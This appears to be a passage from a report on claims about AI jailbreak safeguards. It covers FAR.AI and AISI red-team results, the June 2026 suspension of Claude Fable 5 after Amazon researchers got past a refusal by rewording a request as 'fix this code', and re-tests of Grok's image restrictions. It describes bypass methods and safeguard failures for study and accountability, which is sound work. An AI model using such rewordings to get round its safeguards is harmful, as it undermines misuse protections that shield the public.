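FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires models to resist these attacks. Under version 1.0, known or easily found combinations of the catalogued techniques should not reliably produce usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with defences that several of them already use and have described publicly, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying a model. That would exclude the weakest products, but a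 model that passes may still be insecure, so a vendor that advertised "meets the Minimal Standard" as proof of security would be overclaiming.

### The developers' own statements

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, days after OpenAI published AISI's findings on the same family of models. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round, but FAR.AI found none. All of FAR.AI's attacks also failed against GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. These results are compatible because the tests differed. AISI's experts used inside information to adapt their attacks, and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards as they worked. FAR.AI sent fixed attacks to the models customers could buy.

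OpenAI could truthfully advertise that independent testers found no universal jailbreak in Sol, but this would mislead customers. The system card was more candid. It reported AISI's findings, conceded that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and described the aim as making them take considerable time and effort to discover. The outside results don't show whether Sol's safeguards were OpenAI's "most robust yet", as the company claimed, because AISI published no comparable times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI found nothing in either.

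In June, Anthropic was careful to say only that no tester had "yet" found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. FAR.AI's result a month later is consistent with that, but it adds little about attackers who adapt. Google's researchers had already conceded that refusal training alone wouldn't stop all misuse of Gemini. That concession was honest, but customers couldn't have known from it that a few hundred dollars' worth of random attempts would be enough to find a universal jailbreak.

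FAR.AI complains that developers usually compare a model only with its own predecessor. Such a comparison can reveal little, as in the case of Grok. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI could accurately have advertised better protection against biological misuse. In each of the other four domains, though, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

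A comparison can also depend on how the developer chose the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September model, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these tests attack the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. It also says that OpenAI designed its fixed set of attack prompts to beat earlier models, so it expected those models to score lower. If the 59% comes from those prompts, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose them. Astra's score is more informative, because half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

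### Why protection depends on the topic

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both withstood every attack in biology and failed in the other four domains. AISI likewise found that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse.

Developers build some safeguards for particular topics. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower and more careful model decides whether to block the answer. A request for help with fraud falls outside these topics, so only the model's own refusal and any other protection OpenAI applies can stop it. A strong result for the biology classifier is therefore no evidence of how well the system blocks requests for help with fraud.

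Some topics are also harder to police than others. Few people have a legitimate need for instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block such requests broadly and inconvenience few customers. But security engineers need to know how attacks work, so blocking cybersecurity requests as broadly would interfere with legitimate work. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so its miss rate was almost four times as high in cybersecurity. The two sets of examples may differ in difficulty, and neither figure describes ordinary use, but a company that quoted only the biology figure would overstate how well the system works as a whole.

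Protection can also vary within a topic. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak but refused others in the same category. Protection also depends on how a company releases a model. Users who download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any classifiers. A claim about a company's hosted chatbot therefore doesn't apply to a model that people run themselves.

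### When useless answers count as successes

Testers can also exaggerate how weak a safeguard is. A jailbroken model may begin "Sure, here's how" and then give advice too general to help anyone. A grader that checks only whether the model refused would count this as a successful attack. Researchers published the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024 to correct this by also scoring how useful an answer would be to the attacker.

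FAR.AI used three automated graders to check whether an answer was usable, addressed the request, and contained the harmful details that a full answer would include. It counted an answer as a success only if all three agreed. Its staff then checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless ones as successes and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

These errors inflate low success rates and reduce high ones. If a model really gave harmful help in 1% of attempts, the graders would report about 3%, and most of the apparent successes would be false. If a jailbreak really worked on 80% of requests, they would report about 62%, which is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

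The graders did worst in biology, where they missed 20 of the 60 harmful answers in the sample. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's harmful answers, even a jailbreak that worked on all the biological requests would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because ten jailbreaks passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence than they look. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right, but the errors could make biology look better protected, relative to other topics, than it is.

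Detailed answers can also be wrong. Timm and colleagues did not check accuracy directly, and AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the information. Early jailbreaks often made a model less capable, so an attacker who got past the safeguards might get poor help. This loss of capability seems to be disappearing. OpenAI tested its best automatically discovered jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off, and the model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

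### Limits of outside testing

AISI depends on cooperation. The New York Times reports that it has no regulatory power, receives no information about how the leading models are trained, and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The newspaper's reporter watched four AISI experts get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot, and agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons. Naming it could have helped attackers choose a target, but without the name, the chatbot's customers can't tell that the warning applies to them.

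Anonymity also puts companies that disclose their failures at a disadvantage. The public knows how AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 went because OpenAI published the results. AISI has found major gaps in Claude and Gemini too, according to The New York Times, but the article gives no times for them. A customer who compared only published failures might conclude that OpenAI's safeguards are the worst, when OpenAI may simply have disclosed more.

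FAR.AI can name the models it breaks because it needs no special access, but without that access its tests reveal less. Its researchers sent single messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and did not test models working as agents, where some of AISI's most serious jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 applied. They also couldn't see the classifiers, so they couldn't tell how close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

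Results from both organisations go out of date quickly. By the time OpenAI published AISI's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, it had already worked to block them. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and its successor two weeks later, and the pattern of weaknesses had changed. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, about seven weeks after FAR.AI tested Sol. AISI's red team published findings on Astra later that month, but they covered attacks the model carried out without permission in simulations, not how long its misuse safeguards held out.

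## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026, but a single reported jailbreak had led to its suspension a month earlier. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and minor, while officials described it as dangerous, and few of the outsiders arguing about the report had read it.

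### What Anthropic said at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5, which has fewer, too dangerous for the public and offers it only to approved organisations. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class to selected cyber defenders, saying it hoped to release such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse". In its launch post of June 9, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release" and that it had made Fable 5 "safe for general use".

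Anthropic's post reported that in one set of hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making "any progress". According to the chart's caption, nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests, so the result covers only people who ask openly. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple, and one of the earlier models, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. An unnamed partner also sent single harmful messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the messages.

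Participants in a bounty programme had also spent over 1,000 hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside organisations had not found one for long agentic tasks either, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic added that probably nobody could prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make finding one slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used one widely.

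Anyone who read the whole post carefully would have expected Fable 5's safeguards to fail sometimes, but much of the public saw a shorter version. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), described a block on certain requests as a missing ability, though the article itself described the block correctly. When Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) about likely problems at launch, the example was safeguards blocking harmless requests, although missing dangerous ones was the more serious problem.

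### "Fix this code"

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. During the week Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers tested whether it would help find security flaws. Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls for hacking tools. She describes their tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

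The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look through the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers changed the request to "fix this code". They then took several more steps, partly by hand, to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. An attacker could therefore make the same request and study what the fix changed to locate the flaw, as Kahn (2026) also points out in *‘Fix this code’*. In at least one case, Fable 5 also gave the researchers code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, as Anthropic disclosed on June 30. This code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since a natural way to test a fix is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works.

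Anthropic did not mention the exploit in its first public account, a statement on June 12. It described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and wrote that everything disclosed to it so far was benign or minor. By then, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the government's order. If that report included the exploit, the June 12 account was a half-truth until Anthropic corrected it eighteen days later. "Previously known" also fits the planted flaws poorly, because a model has to discover a newly written flaw but may remember a published one from its training data.

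### The directive of June 12

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they urged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

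Accounts of Anthropic's response conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and dismissed it as not serious. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking gives a similar account, while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused. Both sides may be describing the same calls, with Amodei arguing that there was little to fix and officials hearing a refusal. They also disagree about how much time Anthropic had. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning, but senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking it to cooperate.

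Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the suspension. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Nobody has publicly explained the basis for the suspicion. If officials had good evidence of such access,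 their alarm is easier to understand, but that would be little evidence of how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block what the report described. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Ticong (2026) reported the end of the controls under the headline *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*. Lifting export controls doesn't establish that a model resists jailbreaks, but a salesperson could easily present that headline as an official certificate of security.

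According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic limited the claim to that technique, but didn't report in its June 30 post how many cases it tried or how much they varied. If the cases were Amazon's own prompts with small changes, this was a static test, and attackers who know about the block will word their requests differently. A classifier could stop nearly every request that resembles Amazon's and still miss other ways to get the same information, because many everyday programming requests, including debugging, require a model to notice flaws. Even if under 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who keeps trying can eventually get through.

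A blocked user may still get an answer, because the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how often it does. The figure measures only how often the classifier keeps Fable 5 from answering, which is useful if Fable 5 would otherwise reveal something that Opus 4.8 could not.

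Anthropic disclosed that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Suppose Fable 5 receives 100,000 requests to fix code, 100 of them from attackers, and the classifier catches 99 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, it will block 999 legitimate requests, about ten for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but when attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Customers cannot tell from the "over 99%" figure how often their own legitimate requests will be blocked.

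Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not attach any test results. If its summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on June 12.

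### "Substantially more effective"

On the day of the order, Anthropic claimed that thousands of hours of testing had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". That claim covers every competitor's deployed models, which goes further than the evidence in the launch post. The automated attacks compared Fable 5 only with Anthropic's earlier models. The unnamed partner found Fable 5 the most robust of the models it tested, but the post names only two of the others, both Anthropic's, and the tests used single messages and public techniques.

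Later evidence supports part of the claim. 0DIN, which makes a tool for scanning AI models for weaknesses, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut short its tests of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum and the improvement is probably smaller than the difference in counts. All three are Anthropic models, so the counts don't show how Fable 5 compares with competitors' models. FAR.AI included competitors in its July tests, but it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, available since April, so the tests can't show which of the two resists jailbreaks better.

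Anthropic may have had unpublished results that justified the comparison. What it had published supported the claim that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were stronger than those of its own earlier models. Anthropic came closer to that wording in a June 30 post, which said Fable 5 had "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model". It also described Fable 5 there as "safer for general use", whereas it had called the model "safe" in the launch post.

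### "No universal jailbreak"

Anthropic also wrote on June 12 that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, and nothing published contradicts this. But it named AISI as one of the testers without mentioning AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, which it had disclosed in the launch post three days earlier. Someone who read only the later statement would have thought that AISI had made no progress. The omission makes the claim a half-truth, though a mild one, because Anthropic referred readers to the launch post and predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

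The definition of a universal jailbreak also changed between the two documents. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic defined it as a jailbreak that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A technique that needs extra work for each new situation would not qualify. On June 12, Anthropic described it as a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. More techniques would meet the second definition, so finding no universal jailbreak under it is a stronger result. Anthropic didn't say which definition the testers had applied.

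When Anthropic repeated the claim on June 30, the model had been unavailable to the public for eighteen days. Anthropic said that expert testers had continued to attack it during that time. Independent hackers had been able to test it only in the three days after launch, so their failure to produce a universal jailbreak by the end of June meant much less than it would have if they had had access throughout.

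### "Perfect jailbreak resistance" is not possible

The third claim was that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. The outside tests described earlier support this. Anthropic had, as it said, made the point at launch, though most clearly about universal jailbreaks. The June 12 statement added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, which is closer to what Amazon had found.

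Officials used this candour against the company. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the launch. The official's description is accurate, but it applies to every developer of a capable model. If that knowledge makes a release reckless, a company that discloses the risk looks worse than one that says nothing about it.

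Anthropic sometimes wrote as though the safeguards had removed the risk. In its June 30 post, it described Mythos 5's hacking abilities and then stated that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Both products run on the same model, so this is true only while the safeguards work. A few paragraphs later, Anthropic predicted that people would find some harmful jailbreaks. It could accurately have written, "We have not seen anyone obtain such capabilities from Fable 5", which would have remained true as of that date even if somebody had succeeded the following week.

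### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, since they could get the same results without jailbreaking Fable 5. It tested other models on the flaws from the report, and many less capable ones also identified them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

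This is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but Amazon's researchers had chosen code whose flaws they already knew. Officials feared that an attacker would give Fable 5 a difficult program and have it find a flaw that no other model could. Retesting the easy examples on weaker models can't settle whether that would happen. A useful experiment would test whether the "fix this code" request triggers Fable 5's classifiers on programs with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post describes no such experiment.

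In a follow-up post after the return, Anthropic explained what its classifiers are supposed to allow and block. They should allow users to fix simple or already identified flaws. Searching for flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but the classifiers sometimes block it as a precaution. They should block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, as well as the development of exploits. Most of what Amazon obtained was in the permitted category or close to it, but the exploit was in the category that should be blocked, even if Haiku 4.5 could easily have written it. Anthropic's description of the whole finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" therefore doesn't fit its own categories well.

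### What the critics claimed

Officials had a reasonable case for demanding a fix. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were dangerous in the wrong hands, and within days of the launch a company that both sides trusted had bypassed a refusal with three ordinary words. A day after Jassy's warning, officials could not know what else the technique would work on. Sacks complained that Anthropic had always said safety must come first but had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model". A temporary withdrawal while engineers investigated would have been consistent with Anthropic's earlier warnings.

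But officials went beyond calling for caution. Nolan reports that they maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they felt they had "proof". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official accusing Anthropic of "recklessness". The government published nothing to support the claim about capabilities, and everything known about Amazon's report supports only the weaker claim that one safeguard failed on one kind of request. Showing dangerous capabilities would require a result that attackers could not easily get elsewhere.

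Some commentators also exaggerated. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said the guardrails were meant to ensure that nobody could use Fable 5 to create cyberattacks, and that this restriction had been bypassed. Anthropic had made no such guarantee and had predicted jailbreaks in its launch post. Patching known flaws is also very different from mounting an attack.

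The best-known independent claim came from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who announced a jailbreak days after the launch. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny used several AI agents, claimed to have obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry, and later published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's reply that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers. The system prompt proves little either way, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a security risk. Pliny may well have got Fable 5 to write things it was trained to refuse, but showing that this was dangerous would require comparing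 the answers with what a weaker model gives freely.

0DIN's 11 jailbreaks are better evidence that Fable 5 could fail in more than one way, but the count doesn't show how much harm each one allows. In July, Anthropic invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Anthropic's supporters also overstated their case. Moussouris wrote that Amazon's technique "is not a guardrail bypass". But Fable 5 had refused one request and then done much the same work when the researchers reworded it, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic later called it a bypass. Moussouris argued more convincingly that the safeguard should never have covered such work, because defenders need a model that can find, fix and test. Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence.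 Anthropic did block most of it, and this weakened the model for defence as predicted. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their experience with competing models makes this argument more credible, but according to Moussouris, the others had not read Amazon's paper. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's marketing, because the launch post said Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. If the signatories were right, Anthropic had overstated both the danger of its model and the importance of its safeguards.

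Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's hacking safeguards, though it was of limited use. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* nevertheless reported that outside research had found none. In the same article, Senator Mark Warner avoided the technical dispute. He accepted that export limits on leading models may sometimes be justified, but wanted clear rules and a transparent process for deciding when.

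### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common measure of jailbreak severity. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so ten findings at CJS-1 may matter less than one at CJS-4. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

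| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

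If the capability gain is zero, assessors rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop scoring. Otherwise, they may raise the provisional level if the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs. It allowed attackers to take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. In the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021 and no other tool or model can, so the capability gain is high. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth. The other two scores depend on how much skill the prompt takes to use and whether it is public. Even if the total is modest, assessors could raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one of the grounds for doing so.

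Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0, even if the prompt is one line long and anyone can find it online.

Amazon's technique would get the same rating on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models could match the results. But three common words are about as easy to discover and use as a jailbreak can be, which would put at least one axis other than capability gain at or near its maximum. If those words also led Fable 5 to a flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain would no longer be zero. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether anyone tries the technique on hard targets, and a developer that scores only the examples in a report could rate a serious jailbreak as informational.

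The moving baseline can also mislead. When competitors release more capable models, an old jailbreak adds less capability by comparison, even if the jailbroken model's developer has improved nothing. Measuring severity this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if a company advertises a fall in the average severity of its jailbreaks, the fall might be due to competitors' models getting better at hacking.

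### The November pause

Anthropic paused general releases, as Amodei disclosed in the November essay, because it judged that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Five months before the essay, the company had judged its safeguards robust enough to release Fable 5.

The two judgements are compatible, because a more capable model gives attackers more to gain and so needs stronger safeguards. The June claim that Fable 5's safeguards were better than any before them did not compare their strength with the model's danger. Amodei made that comparison in November and reported that the safeguards fell short. A published threshold, such as how many hours of expert attack the classifiers must withstand, would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic ends the pause for the right reason.

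## Grok's image restrictions and the tests that followed

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it claimed to have blocked one technique. On January 14 of that year, the social media platform X had made a claim that sounded much broader. It said it had stopped people from using Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress strangers in photographs, which they had been doing for about two weeks. Journalists were still getting such images from Grok in February.

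Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok. According to KQED, Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. SpaceXAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

### The wave of images

Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). A user could tag Grok in a reply to someone else's photo and ask for an altered version. KQED reports, citing court filings, that a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photo of herself on January 2 and discovered the next day that Grok had made a new image from it and posted the result publicly.

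The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated. From this, it estimated that users made and posted about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, or 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of them appeared to depict children.

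The estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The scale was enormous even allowing for this uncertainty, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, turns the estimate into a minimum by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

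The first promise of a fix came from Grok's account. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the account about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were "urgently fixing". Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) later attributed the same words to xAI. If the chatbot generated the post, it was poor evidence that any engineer was working on the problem, because chatbots can produce plausible but false statements about themselves. X's safety team published its first official response the same day. The team blamed users and threatened to suspend them but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

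The following week, the company limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok.

### The scope of the January 14 statement

X's safety team then announced three restrictions, which TechSpot (2026), DW and Channels TV (2026) quote in part.

| Restriction | Product | Users | Places |
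|---|---|---|---|
| No editing of photos to show real people in revealing clothing | The Grok account on X | All, including paying subscribers | Everywhere |
| No creating or editing of images | The Grok account on X | Those who do not pay | No limit given |
| No generating of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Grok and X | All | Only where such images are illegal |

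The worldwide ban on editing did not cover Grok's separate app and website. It also applied only to changing existing photos, so in a country with no law against such images, a subscriber could still ask Grok to generate a new picture of a real person in underwear.

Even X's main claim, that it had blocked "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", was ambiguous. It could mean that Grok would no longer edit photos of people already wearing revealing clothing, which would not stop a stranger from altering a photo of someone fully dressed. Most journalists took it to mean that Grok would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing, and X probably meant that.

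News organisations disagreed about how much X had promised. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) applied the claim to the whole chatbot, although it quoted the narrower wording. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) made the opposite mistake, reporting that the editing ban applied only where such images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguished between the restrictions, and The Washington Times (2026) specified that the ban covered "the X version" of Grok. Reporters read the statement in these different ways within a day, so ordinary users can hardly have known what protection they had.

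### The re-tests

Within days, testers found that Grok's app and website could still produce sexualized images. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, told WIRED that the group could still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok's website "in ways that Grok on X cannot" (*Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*). Bouchaud could also upload a photo of a person to Grok Imagine, the image tool, and have it put them in a bikini. Some users, though, told WIRED that they could no longer make the images they used to.

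A think tank's analysis from mid-January has limited relevance to whether X kept its promise to restrict images of real people. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that an overwhelming majority of the user-made content the think tank examined showed nudity or sexual activity. X had not promised to restrict nudity in general, so an image would be evidence of a broken promise only if it showed a real person and came from a product and place that the restrictions covered.

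Reuters ran the most prominent re-test, published on February 3 as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok dozens of prompts to see whether it would sexualise people who had not agreed to it, often telling it that the subject did not consent, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Grok still produced such images some of the time. In one exchange, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, it made a more degrading picture of a man after the reporter wrote that the man was crying about what he had seen.

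The reporters also found that the fix had partly worked. According to the Reuters text on LexisNexis, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them on request. Grok did not produce full nudity for Reuters, according to dev.ua. AI Forensics had obtained nudity in January, so xAI may have tightened the chatbot in the meantime, or the two groups may have asked for different things.

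Reporters chose only a few dozen prompts, so their tests can't show how often Grok complied with ordinary users. But Reuters tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. xAI's competitors had therefore already found ways to block such requests, which were not jailbreaks that any system might have missed.

Neither X nor xAI gave Reuters a detailed answer. xAI repeatedly sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", which it had also sent to reporters in early January. But the company had been told about the gap by February 3 at the latest.

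In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on Grok's platform. Hosting such content is a separate failure from generating it, because a company can block every new request and still leave the old images online.

### False, narrow or incomplete

X's statement may have been false, which would explain these results. X wrote that it had already put the measures in place, but The Washington Times mentioned several reports that suggested otherwise. If the block had not yet reached some users on January 14, the claim was false that day, even if it became true within the week. A company can avoid this by checking the fix on the live product before announcing it.

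Another explanation is that the statement was true of one product and the public took it to cover all of them. This fits most of the evidence. WIRED's sources and Reuters both found a real difference between Grok's account on X and Grok elsewhere, the same distinction the statement made. There is an innocent reason for that distinction, since X's safety team is responsible for X. But people who feared that a stranger would use Grok to undress them in a photo had no reason to care which version the stranger used, and anyone could make an image on the website and then post it on X. If X knew that the app and website still allowed such edits, its statement was a half-truth. X could have corrected it by adding, "These limits do not yet apply to the Grok app or Grok.com."

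The fix may also have worked only for some wordings. TechSpot mentioned early reports that the restriction was easy to bypass, and Virginia alleges that users openly traded jailbreak prompts and that the companies were slow to block them. A filter that catches widely publicized requests may miss paraphrases of them. In that case, the company could honestly say that it had blocked common requests, but not that it had prevented the edits.

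These explanations can all be partly right. A tester could separate them by sending the same requests and photos to the account on X, the app and the website, on the same day and from the same country, and then repeating the requests in different words. Failures on the X account with the original wording would point to a false claim. Failures only on the app or website would point to a claim that was true only of the X account, and failures only after rewording would point to an incomplete fix.

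### Which investigations depend on the statement

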